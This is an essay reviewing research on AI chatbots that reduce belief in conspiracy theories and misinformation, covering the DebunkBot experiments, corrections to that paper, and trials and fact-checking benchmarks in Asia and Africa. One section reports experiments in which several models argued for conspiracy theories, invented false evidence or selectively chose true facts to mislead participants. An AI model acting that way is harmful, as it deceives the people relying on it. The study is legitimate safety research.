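Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) proposed in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that earlier corrections lacked depth and personalization. Committed believers often know more about their theory than the people arguing with them. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Rand worked, an effective rebuttal needs personalized arguments and a vast store of information, and a large language model can supply both. A chatbot can also hold thousands of conversations at once and, in principle,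 do so in languages in which no fact-checker publishes.

Many psychologists thought instead that conspiracy theories satisfy needs, such as a need for certainty or control, and that evidence cannot remove those needs. If they were right, even a perfectly tailored rebuttal would fail.

### The DebunkBot experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested their idea on Americans in an online survey, using a chatbot called DebunkBot. Each participant went through these steps:

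1. She described a conspiracy theory that she found convincing, and her evidence for it, in her own words.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's most advanced model, condensed this into one sentence. She rated her confidence that the sentence was true, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
3. The survey randomly assigned her to discuss the theory with the AI (a 60% chance) or to discuss something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats.
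4. If she was to discuss the theory, the AI received her reasons and her rating, with an instruction to persuade her that the theory was wrong. They exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average. She knew she was talking to an AI.
5. She rated the same sentence again. In the first experiment, the researchers also asked her ten days and two months later.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group (95% CI 13.8 to 19.7). Their belief fell by 21%, which implies a drop from about 83 to 65, so on average they still thought the theory was more likely true than false. But 27% of them ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points and the fall was 19%.

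Participants who returned after two months were tested unaided, and their belief had not changed significantly since the conversation. About a third of participants did not return. If all of them had gone back to their original belief, the average effect would still have been large, at about 11 points. In the ten-country vaccine trial, by contrast, corrections lost more than half of their effect within two weeks.

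The effect size in the first experiment was 1.15, about three times the 0.39 that Chan and Albarracin estimate for corrections of science misinformation, but the comparison is misleading because the analysis included only people who started above 50 on the scale. Their scores had an implied standard deviation of only about 15 points. In a sample that included doubters, the standard deviation might be 30 points, and the same 16.8-point fall would give an effect size of 0.56.

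Among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, the effect was 5.8 points (95% CI 0.3 to 11.4), about half the average in the second experiment. This gives some support to the psychologists who stress needs and identity, but their account predicts almost no change.

A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 claims the AI made in a sample of conversations and judged 127 true and one misleading. It is harder to tell whether the conversations made people more discerning. Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell by 3.05 points on average, while it rose by 1.64 in the control group. Either better reasoning or general scepticism could explain this. About 1% of participants named a true theory, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. Their belief in these theories did not fall significantly, but there were too few of them to rule out a large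 drop.

### Errors in the published paper

The study won a prize from the publisher of *Science* in February 2026. In June, the journal issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while editors look into it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper and the published analysis code applied different screening rules, and that a mistake in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had reported both problems to the journal. They said their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

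In the paper's author manuscript, the two samples of 774 and 1,553 people add up to 2,327, but the abstract gives 2,190.

In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data with screened samples of 748 and 1,346, which are 3% and 13% smaller than before. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief before and after the conversation. The summary of the corrected data still reports a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The team put the revised estimates and a detailed record of the changes in a separate archive. The more precise figures given above come from the 2024 manuscript, so they are provisional.

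The best reason to trust the main result is independent replication. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced it in two experiments at Dartmouth College. Errors in the original dataset could not have affected those experiments. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, independently worked through the original study and described its method as an important advance on the mostly static materials of earlier research.

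### Whether facts do the persuading

A chatbot might persuade people through its evidence, but also through its politeness or because people think a machine has no agenda. *Just the Facts* (2026), by the same group, tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people and found that the effect held across most of them. In one version, the researchers told the AI to persuade without counterevidence, alternative explanations or any other appeal to reason. It talked about storytelling instead, and told one participant that the moon-landing theory was like a thrilling book.

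The group concludes from its own and related research that chatbots persuade mainly by presenting many relevant facts coherently. But facts may not always be necessary. One participant's belief in a theory about the assassination of President Kennedy fell from 76 to 40 after the AI, barred from using evidence, compared such stories to a game of telephone. Individual cases like this cannot show the average effect, and some people would have changed their rating anyway.

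*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a preregistered experiment with 955 people that tested whether it matters that the messenger is an AI. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, explains that belief fell whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. This agrees with the earlier experiments on fixed corrections in which content mattered more than sender.

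In the DebunkBot experiments, participants with more trust in generative AI and public institutions changed their beliefs more. Even among those with minimal trust in AI, the estimated fall in belief ranged from about 7 to 14 points.

*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing a chatbot with an ordinary correction. The study recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. Some had a conversation in which the AI tailored its information to their claim, and others had one that also appealed to their values. Both kinds of conversation reduced confidence in the claim more than either a control conversation or a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. The two kinds did not differ significantly in their effect.

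This result fits the idea that the bare verdicts in the Minas Gerais experiment failed because they came without reasons. But it doesn't show that the reasons must be tailored to each person, because the conversations also differed from the simple statement in length and evidence. A better test would give some participants a good fact-check of the same length that answers the usual arguments for the theory. If that worked as well as the chatbot, fact-checkers could get most of the benefit without a live AI system.

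### New rumours and prejudice

Fact-checkers often deal with rumours about unfolding events, when they have little evidence to offer. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) covers the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In the days after the attempt on Trump, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman or his motives. Conversations with an AI still reduced belief in conspiracy theories about both events.

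For the first event, an earlier version of the paper gives an effect size of 0.38 among 789 American adults, well below the figures for older theories in the DebunkBot experiments. A shortage of facts could explain the difference, but so could the different sample and questions. There was also suggestive evidence that the conversations affected how people judged later, related events.

*Human-AI dialogue research*, by Rand, Pennycook and Costello, lists further work on climate scepticism, parents' worries about HPV vaccination and antisemitic conspiracy theories. The antisemitism experiment involved 1,224 Americans who endorsed such a theory. Talking to the AI substantially lowered their belief in it, and participants who had viewed Jews unfavourably came to view them more favourably. Antisemitic theories are a harder test than moon-landing theories because they are tied to hostility towards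 a group, as are many Indian rumours about cow slaughter.

### The same method can spread false beliefs

If a chatbot works by presenting many apparent facts, it might persuade people of false claims just as well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI instructed to argue for or against it.

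For the first experiment, researchers removed the safeguards from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when it argued for it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size, but 16% of participants who heard the case against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

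The standard version of GPT-4o gave nearly the same results, because its safeguards rarely stopped it from promoting a theory. When it argued for one, 23% of its checkable claims were false. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger than those of the chatbot that argued against it.

Costello and colleagues then told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. False claims fell to 6%, and the rise in belief when the model argued for a theory shrank from 11.9 points to 4.6. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, not significantly less than without the instruction. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it while setting out the facts.

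A rule against false statements reduces the danger but does not remove it. When the model followed the rule while arguing for the theory, it still had 64% of its original effect. It could do this by selecting true facts that suggest a false conclusion. Checking each sentence would not catch the problem, because a chatbot might truthfully say, for example, that a vaccine's maker once paid a large fine and that a regulator used to work there, and leave the user to infer a cover-up.

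The fourth experiment compared four of the most advanced models of the time. The researchers left the usual safeguards in place but allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Conversations in which it promoted the theory as told | Its claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
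| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. Developers can therefore build a persuasive model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories, but three of the four models lacked this protection. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the figures show how much safeguards can vary but don't measure how any current product behaves.

Two other results were more hopeful. In the first experiment, belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started after a second AI conversation told people that the first conversation had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Outside an experiment, though, a misled user may never hear that the chatbot was wrong. The second result came from asking participants to write a mock social media post before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against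 a theory cut the proportion who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, but no model told to promote a theory significantly increased that proportion. Participants reported only their intentions, and these may not match what they would actually post.

People in these experiments could not check the facts as they talked, and they believed an AI about as readily when it invented evidence as when it did not. A chatbot's success in changing minds is therefore not evidence that it is accurate.

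### From American samples to other countries

The participants in the DebunkBot experiments were American, as were those in the experiments on unfolding events, election denial and the promotion of false theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand say the method still needs testing in other countries and cultures, and trials have begun in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Applying the American results elsewhere requires several assumptions.

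Users must be able to hold a written conversation. DebunkBot participants had to pass an English writing test, and the AI's replies often ran to hundreds of words. One wave of the second experiment also excluded 312 of 1,427 people for using a mobile phone. Where most people go online only by phone, that rule would exclude most of the population. A voice assistant might avoid these problems, but it would be a different intervention, since people cannot skim a spoken list of evidence or easily go back over it.

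The model must also have access to the relevant facts. English-language writers have spent decades rebutting theories about the moon landing and the Kennedy assassination, and a model can draw on that work. It may find nothing on a rumour about a vaccination team in one district of Bihar. The near-perfect accuracy score was for popular American theories discussed in English, and a model may make more errors in other languages.

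The case also assumes that people hold the belief for reasons that evidence can address. Someone who trusts a rumour because her sister sent it might give the chatbot a factual reason, and still believe the rumour after the chatbot refutes that reason. The weaker effect among people who cared most about their theory suggests that this would reduce the benefit but not remove it. In the 2026 experiments, political identity and religiosity did not reliably predict how much the AI could persuade people. This is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence about places where a rumour can set one religious community against another.

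AI dialogue can correct misinformation reliably only if whoever runs the chatbot wants it to be accurate. Governments and parties that already control much of a country's press could run their own fact-checking assistants, and the 2026 experiments suggest that users would find them helpful and trustworthy even when the assistants misled them.

Finally, people must choose to use the chatbot. The researchers paid their participants and doubt that many committed believers would seek out a chatbot that disagrees with them. If 2% of the people who believe a rumour talked to the chatbot and their belief fell by 12 points, the average fall among all believers would be 0.24 points. An ordinary fact-check that lowers belief by 5 points would do about as much if 5% of believers read it.

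## AI-delivered corrections tested in Asia, Africa and Latin America

Researchers have begun to test AI corrections on people in India, Singapore, China and a few other places. Most of these trials tested chatbots that check facts or answer questions about vaccines, and one tested AI-made videos. None closely copies the DebunkBot experiments on Americans, but they can still show which weaknesses of ordinary corrections AI removes.

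### A fact-checking chatbot in three countries

The trial closest to a test of an AI fact-checking assistant took place in the United States, India and Singapore. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, studied genuine photographs with false captions. One Indian item paired a news photograph of Singapore's trains with a boast about the metro reaching India's cities. They randomly assigned 4,282 people from online survey panels to four groups:

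- A control group saw unrelated news.
- A links group saw links to the original sources, without explanation.
- A static group read a written fact-check with an explanation.
- A chatbot group went through a scripted conversation in five steps. The chatbot asked them to compare the picture with the caption and then with other evidence, and gave its verdict only at the end.

Jaidka and colleagues report a sample of about 2,200, but that is the number of people in the comparison between the chatbot and control groups. The panels recruited 1,502 Americans, 1,560 Indians and 1,220 Singaporeans. Two-thirds of the Indians were under 35, and fewer than 2% were 65 or older. The chatbot borrowed its steps from Sniffer, a detector of false captions that scored 88.4% on a standard benchmark, but the conversation ran on Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model from Meta. The benchmark score therefore doesn't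 measure the chatbot's accuracy.

Immediately afterwards, the three treated groups differed from the control group as follows.

| Format | Discernment (d) | Willingness to share false items (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Links | 0.019 | −0.120 |
| Written fact-check | 0.042 | −0.109 |
| Chatbot | 0.097 | −0.122 |

Only the chatbot significantly improved discernment (p = 0.023), by 0.06 points on a five-point scale. The school classes in Bihar produced a gain about three times as large, measured in standard deviations. It is unclear whether the chatbot worked better than the written fact-check. The two groups differed by 0.034 points, with a standard error of about 0.027, so chance could easily explain the difference.

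General scepticism could also account for some of the gain. Jaidka and colleagues scored discernment as average accuracy across items, which works if the true and false items are balanced. But they describe all six items as fake news in one place and as a mix of true and false in another. If most were false, doubting everything would raise the score. The sharing question has the same weakness because it covered only false items.

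All three formats reduced willingness to share by almost the same amount, so the cause was probably something they had in common. Everyone in the treated groups saw the original captions. Before measuring the outcomes, the researchers also told them that they had seen many true and false items, and that alone might make people more careful.

The reductions in sharing were mostly statistically significant in India and Singapore but not in the United States. This is weak evidence that Americans responded differently, because the drop in sharing with the chatbot was not much smaller in the United States (0.13 points) than in India (0.17).

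### One week later

Jaidka and colleagues surveyed some of the participants again a week later, without the chatbot. Discernment had changed about as much in the links and written fact-check groups as in the control group. In the chatbot group it had fallen by 0.100 points relative to the control group (p = 0.09).

The chatbot group had started about 0.062 points ahead of people who had received no correction, so a relative fall of 0.062 would erase its lead. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.22 to a rise of 0.02, which includes no loss, the loss of the whole gain, and a loss large enough to leave people worse at judging claims than if they had never used the chatbot. The best guess is that the gain disappeared, but the evidence that the chatbot did lasting harm is weak.

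Jaidka and colleagues also report that the effects of richer, more interactive formats faded more. But the links and the written fact-check had improved discernment so little that their effects could hardly fade.

The strongest sign of harm comes from India, where discernment fell both on familiar claims and on claims the chatbot had never discussed. The fall was 0.163 points (p = 0.075) when the researchers compared the follow-up with the average of all the earlier items, and 0.528 (p = 0.0008) when they used only the last false item. They treat the larger result as solid because it had 92% power, but they calculated that power from the observed effect, and a large observed effect produces a high figure whether or not it is accurate. In Singapore, discernment fell only on repeated items, and one American test pointed in the opposite direction. With so many ways to divide the data, a few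 striking results are to be expected.

The sample sizes raise smaller doubts. The Indian comparison included 446 people in the chatbot group, although the researchers had assigned only 384 to it. The follow-up samples for the three countries add up to 2,046, but the pooled analysis used 2,142.

The most important result for generalizing across cultures is a test of whether fading differed by country. It found no significant difference (p = 0.77), and Jaidka and colleagues conclude that fading did not vary by country. But each national estimate was so imprecise that the observed differences would be unsurprising whether the countries were identical or differed a good deal.

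The estimated falls were 0.007 points in the United States, 0.145 in Singapore and 0.163 in India. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.09 for both the American and Indian estimates, so the 95% interval for the difference between them runs from a fall 0.41 points larger in India to one 0.10 points smaller. The chatbot's immediate gain was 0.062 points, so the data are compatible with identical fading in the two countries and with a difference several times larger than that gain.

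The trial had low statistical power. If the effects of the corrections truly faded as much as estimated, it had a 41% chance of detecting the decline in India, 24% in Singapore and 49% with all three countries pooled. Testing for differences between countries requires even more people, so the result doesn't show whether corrections fade equally everywhere or faster in India.

A smaller study had already suggested that chatbots don't teach people to judge news for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people discussed real and fake news items with an AI over a month. Their accuracy rose by 21% while they had the AI's help, but their unaided accuracy was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start. Everyone used the AI and the items changed between sessions, so harder items or fatigue could explain some of that drop.

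### Feeling informed

Chatbots may also mislead people about how much they know. In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* (2025), Jaidka and Furniturewala randomly assigned people in the United States and India to receive political information in one of four formats. Those who received articles retrieved by GPT-4o said they had learned more but were worse at spotting misinformation, especially in the chatbot formats. Women and non-binary participants learned more than men but also lost more accuracy.

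According to Jaidka and colleagues, people in the study who got the information from a chatbot were more confident but less discerning than people who got the same content as a plain list. If that is right, the conversational format caused the difference, not the articles. The abstract gives a sample of 922 people, but Jaidka and colleagues give 894. About 95% of the Indian participants had a master's degree or doctorate, so lack of schooling cannot explain the result, and the study provides very little evidence about most Indians.

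Chatbots sometimes inform people as well as other sources do. In the British study *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people gained as much political knowledge from chatbots as from their own web searches. But political knowledge is a different outcome from the ability to recognise a false story.

The three-country trial found no general increase in confidence, and in India the chatbot made people slightly less sure of their judgements (d = −0.14). This may be because it questioned people and showed them evidence against the caption, whereas the political chatbot guided its users through news articles. The difference comes from one significant result among several, so it is only weak evidence that designers could avoid overconfidence by making a chatbot ask more questions.

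### AI-made videos in Delhi

Text chatbots exclude people who cannot read well. A trial in Delhi tested whether AI could make spoken corrections for them. The AI generated a fixed video that the women in the trial could not argue with, so the results are more relevant to the choice of messenger than to dialogue.

For *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos*, Rani, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked twelve local doctors, pharmacists and health workers which false beliefs they encountered most often. These included the beliefs that vaccines cause infertility and that childlessness is a curse a faith healer can lift. The researchers then recruited women from literacy centres that taught skills such as reading a bus number, and kept only those who held at least one of five such beliefs. In all, 434 women completed the study.

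Women in two of the groups watched a 12-minute video that explained why ten beliefs were false, while a third group of 84 women saw no video. In one version the presenter looked like a local health worker and called herself Ganga Devi, and in the other she looked Western and called herself Amy. Both spoke the same Hindi script and said they were artificial, but half of the women interviewed about the videos still thought the presenter was a real person.

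Interviewers read out questions about the beliefs and scored the answers from −1, full agreement with the false belief, to +1, full rejection.

| Group | Before the video | Right after | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local-looking presenter | 0.203 | 0.324 | 0.121 |
| Western-looking presenter | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.064 |
| No video | 0.039 | Not measured | Not measured |

After adjusting for starting scores, Rani and colleagues found that women who saw the local-looking presenter ended 0.099 points higher than those who saw the Western-looking one (d = 0.31, p = 0.005). But a simple comparison of the two groups' gains would not be statistically significant, because the gains differ by only 0.057 and the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.04. Adjusting is standard in randomized trials and is right if the groups started unequal by chance, but comparing gains may be safer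 if dropouts or exclusions made the groups different.

Both groups still scored above their starting points after three weeks, by 0.139 and 0.072 points. The local presenter's advantage had disappeared at two weeks, when the Western-looking presenter was slightly ahead, but at three weeks it was larger than at any earlier point (d = 0.43). Noisy measurement is a more likely explanation than beliefs changing and then changing back, since the same woman's scores in different sessions correlated at only 0.24.

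Comparing the video groups with the control group, which saw no video, probably overstates the videos' effects. Rani and colleagues report that the video with the local-looking presenter closed 30% of the gap between the control group's score and full rejection of the false beliefs. But both video groups scored higher than the control group before they saw anything. Measured from each group's own starting score, the videos closed about 15% of the gap with the local-looking presenter and 7% with the Western-looking one.

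The researchers also interviewed the control group only once. By the last session, women in the video groups were answering some questions for the fourth time. There was no control group at that stage, so it is impossible to tell how much of their lasting gain came from practice with the questions.

After the video, interviewers also asked about beliefs that it had covered but that they had not asked about beforehand. On these, the local-looking presenter had no detectable advantage over the Western-looking one. When Rani and colleagues allowed for the groups' different starting scores, neither video had any detectable effect. These questions should have been easier than judging a new rumour, because the video had already given the answers. Perhaps being asked about a belief beforehand made women listen for the explanation. If so, asking a few questions at the start would be an easy improvement.

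The presenter's appearance mattered most for beliefs that families and neighbours enforce, such as that infertility is always the woman's fault. Three weeks after the video, the local-looking presenter's advantage was d = 0.80 for these beliefs and 0.18 for gaps in medical knowledge, such as how vaccines work. Experiments on written corrections had found that the sender made little difference, and this result suggests an exception for socially enforced beliefs. It needs replication, because the researchers sorted the beliefs into the two types themselves and the pattern did not appear when women first encountered a question.

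The trial also relied on what women told an interviewer after watching the video, usually in a group at their literacy centre. Some may have given the answers they thought the centre wanted. Checks of vaccination records or pregnancy registrations would show whether the women's behaviour changed. One woman said that her husband and mother-in-law might think she was acting too clever if she showed them the video, so some women may accept a correction and still not act on it.

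Video removes the need to read, but 17% of the women in the trial could not use a phone at all and another 26% needed help using one. Staff played the videos for everyone, so the results apply more to supervised lessons than to links sent on WhatsApp.

### Vaccine chatbots

The trials with the largest effects on behaviour come from China and Hong Kong, where researchers measured vaccination as well as belief. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15 in Shanghai and in cities and rural counties of Anhui province. The researchers randomly assigned whole school classes to usual care or two weeks' access to a chatbot built on GPT-4 that drew its answers from information experts had checked. HPV is the virus that causes almost all cervical cancer, and most Chinese families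 pay for the vaccine themselves.

After two weeks, 7.1% of parents with the chatbot had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others. Most of these parents had only booked. In the chatbot group, 17 girls had been vaccinated, compared with 1 in the other group. The vaccine that most parents preferred often had a wait of half a year or more.

Parents with the chatbot also became slightly better at rejecting rumours, from 2.5 to 2.7 correct out of four, while the others stayed at 2.4. Their willingness to vaccinate and confidence in the vaccine did not change significantly compared with the other group. Over 70% of the parents in China were willing before they started. The ten-country trial of fact-checks changed belief but not willingness to be vaccinated. The chatbot probably helped parents mostly by answering practical questions and sending them to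 a doctor. Among parents with the chatbot, 49% went to one, against 18% without it. The researchers also sent the chatbot group a reminder every four days, which may explain part of the effect.

A trial among South Asian immigrants in Hong Kong supports the idea that practical help mattered. Wong, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, gave half of their 610 participants an app with a chatbot that followed fixed rules and used no generative AI. The app offered information and reminders, helped people find a clinic and book, and could connect them to trained staff. Right after the programme, 57.8% of that group had been vaccinated against flu, compared with 1.3% of those still waiting for the app.

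For COVID-19 vaccination the figures were 2.0% and 0.3%, and the difference was not significant, although the same app had a large effect on uptake of the other vaccine among the same people. Their stated intention to get the COVID-19 vaccine did rise, but it was a poor guide to what they did. Over three-quarters of them had already had COVID-19 in the past year and may have seen little reason for another dose.

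*Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* (Lee, Dabak and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier kind of chatbot in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore in 2022. Users could browse common questions or type their own, in Thai, English or Chinese, through Facebook Messenger or WhatsApp. Participants had a child, parent or grandparent who was unvaccinated or whose vaccination they had delayed.

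The results were mixed. In Thailand, 4.3% of parents who used the chatbot lost confidence that vaccines work, compared with 17% of other parents. In Hong Kong, 26% of parents who used it became less willing to vaccinate their child, compared with 12% of others. In Singapore, 29% of those who used it lost confidence that vaccines are safe, compared with 10% of others.

Lee and colleagues randomized 2,045 people but analysed only 748, because most of the others did not finish. The groups they compared had 45 to 109 people each. Six of their 34 comparisons of confidence and willingness were significant, and chance alone would produce about two. The two harmful results were only just significant (p = 0.028 and 0.041), so they are weak evidence of a backfire. With so many dropouts, none of the results, good or bad, reliably describe the people who started.

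*Conversations with a concern-addressing chatbot increase COVID-19 vaccination intentions* (Rosenzweig and Offer-Westort) reports that a scripted chatbot that addressed people's particular concerns raised intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria. The Hong Kong result is a reason not to assume that these users went on to get vaccinated.

A search of one large preprint server for 2025 and 2026 found no trial in Latin America or Africa of corrections delivered by chatbots built on large language models. Such trials may exist elsewhere, and Costello, Pennycook and Rand say that trials have begun in both regions. Brazil would be an especially useful place to compare a chatbot with a written explanation, because verdicts without explanations failed in Minas Gerais.

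### Which limits AI shares, eases and adds

AI corrections share the main weakness of fact-checks: correcting one claim does little to help people judge the next. The lasting DebunkBot results don't contradict this, because Americans mostly kept their new view of the theory they had discussed, while participants in the three-country trial also judged new claims. If a chatbot tells a woman in Lucknow that a photograph comes from Singapore, it may permanently correct her view of that photograph and still leave her unable to check the next one.

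They also rely on the same kind of participants, people who are online and willing to take part. Even the Chinese trial, which recruited through schools rather than online panels, excluded anyone whose reading difficulties would prevent them from taking part.

Chatbots help most clearly with the problem that one message has to serve everybody. The Chinese parents typed 16,950 questions, of which about a quarter concerned safety and side effects and 13% were about who was eligible and at what age. A mother in Anhui could not have learned whether her daughter was old enough for the vaccine from an article refuting the rumour that it causes infertility. AI can also produce spoken material in a local language without filming a new presenter for every community. Lee and colleagues found that less educated users often gained more confidence than graduates, which is encouraging for a tool meant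 for the general public, though the samples were small.

Chatbots can keep users waiting or misunderstand them, which written fact-checks don't do. In the three-country trial, one Singaporean complained of waiting two minutes for a reply, and an American said that the chatbot kept repeating itself. Newer models should reduce these faults. The tendency to feel well informed after a chat may be harder to remove, because a fluent, attentive reply can make people trust an answer they have not checked.

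Getting people to start a conversation is also harder than showing them a headline, and the Asian trials relied on familiar institutions to do it. In China, teachers recruited the parents, and 81% of those offered the chatbot used it. In Delhi, literacy centres provided both the audience and the screen. A company that launches a fact-checking chatbot on WhatsApp without the support of a school, clinic or local group should expect much lower use.

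## How accurate AI fact-checking is across languages and regions

The chatbots in the Asian trials used facts that people had prepared in advance. Experts had checked the material behind the Chinese vaccine chatbot, and researchers in the three-country trial already knew where each photograph came from. An AI fact-checking assistant on a messaging app has no prepared facts for most of what users send. Since a chatbot can persuade people of false claims about as easily as true ones, how much it helps depends on how often it is right.

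### From a forwarded message to a verdict

Suppose a woman in Kano, in northern Nigeria, forwards a voice note and a photograph to an AI assistant. The speaker switches between Hausa and English and says that soldiers opened fire in a village market that morning. The photograph of burnt stalls is genuine, but it is from a fire in another town four years earlier.

The assistant first has to work out what the message claims. If it mishears the name of the village when transcribing the recording, everything it does afterwards concerns the wrong place. It also has to compare the photograph with the words. *VeriTaS*, a test of automated fact-checking (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026), separately tests whether an image is authentic, whether it shows what the post says, whether the statement is true and whether it leaves out something important. The Kano photograph is authentic but doesn't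 show what the speaker says, so an assistant that only looked for signs of AI generation would not flag it.

Next the assistant looks for evidence. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) divides this into finding documents related to the claim and picking out the sentences that support or refute it. To expose the photograph, the assistant needs an earlier copy, which may survive only in private chats. Human Progress' *LLMs Show Promising Capabilities for Fact-Checking on Social Media* describes an AI system that wrote notes on X posts for three months and searched both the web and X itself. But no assistant can search other people's WhatsApp groups that way. And if no reporter went to the village, the search may return an article about a real shooting in the next state, which looks like confirmation.

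The assistant then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Finding no reports is weaker evidence against a claim in places where fewer events are reported online. Suppose a story about a shooting has an even chance of being true before the search, and that false stories never produce news reports. If 90% of real shootings in a British town are reported online within a day, finding nothing cuts the probability to about 9%. If only 30% are in a Nigerian village, it falls only to 41%. The verdict for the village should be that the evidence is insufficient, and a model that treats the village like the town will be far too confident that the story is false.

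Finally, the assistant has to explain its verdict in a language and form the woman can use. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) covers general tests of several models, including Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1, in 14 African languages. Translating into those languages from English or French was notably harder than the other tasks. An assistant that reasons in English could therefore reach the right answer and then garble it in translation.

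Errors at each step add up. If each of the four steps succeeds 95% of the time, and any failure spoils the answer, the whole process succeeds 81% of the time. At 85% per step, it succeeds about half the time.

### Accuracy by language

Researchers found clear gaps in accuracy between languages in models from 2024 and 2025. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on 61,514 claims in multiple languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims. All the models misjudged factual-sounding claims more often than opinions, which is a problem because people usually present rumours as facts.

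An assistant can skip most of the work of fact-checking a claim if it recognises that someone has already checked it. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) tested this ability and found that most models did worse on non-English input and in languages rarer in their training data.

AfrIFact provides the most detailed evidence on African languages. It has more than 18,000 claims in English and ten African languages, including Amharic and Zulu. Human translators put the same health claims and the same World Health Organization articles into every language, so if a system does worse on them in Igbo than in English, the subject matter cannot be the cause.

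AfriE5, a search model adapted for African languages, scored 0.298 out of 1 in English at finding relevant material for the health claims, and averaged 0.222 in the African languages. Three general-purpose search models scored about half as high in African languages as in English. The English scores are also low, so much of the difficulty lies in the task itself.

Azime and colleagues also found that language models could not reliably judge claims in African languages, even when the test supplied the document. In the best cases, giving a model three worked examples, one for each possible verdict, improved performance by 43%, and further training on the task improved accuracy by 26%. These results suggest that developers could close part of the gap with little effort if they tested their models in these languages.

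AI performance varies across African languages. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Swahili, which has the most data of the report's 14 languages, consistently did best, so a good result in Swahili is weak evidence about Wolof or Twi.

The strongest models of early 2026 show a smaller gap. Rothermel and colleagues built VeriTaS from 25,000 claims that 104 fact-checking organizations had checked in 54 languages, and tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on it, with and without web search. Of all the models tested, only GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 clearly struggled with non-English claims. Claims that came with a video were the hardest. Newer models have since replaced the three leading ones, and there is little reason to expect them to be worse.

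This is good evidence that a language gap is no longer inevitable, but the way VeriTaS selects claims makes them easier to check than those people receive on WhatsApp. Professional fact-checkers had already examined every claim in it, so languages without fact-checkers are missing. Rothermel and colleagues also needed the original post for each claim, and they discarded more than half of the fact-checks that reached this stage because they could not recover it. This requirement probably removes most rumours that spread in private messages. Because fact-checkers publish so few confirmations, the team used AI models to rewrite false claims into true ones, which may differ from the true stories that people doubt.

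Many organizations could not afford to run the leading models on every message. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, in four languages, with evidence degraded in four ways to imitate the incomplete and misleading material that real searches return. Accuracy fell further in the languages with less training data. Translating the Greek and Romanian text into English first recovered part of the loss, and the Qwen model performed better in both languages than the Llama model did. The study used only 190 claims per language, and neither Greek nor Romanian is a language of the Global South, but the result suggests that an assistant built on a small, cheap model may still have the language gap that the best models have mostly closed.

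### Accuracy by region of the claim

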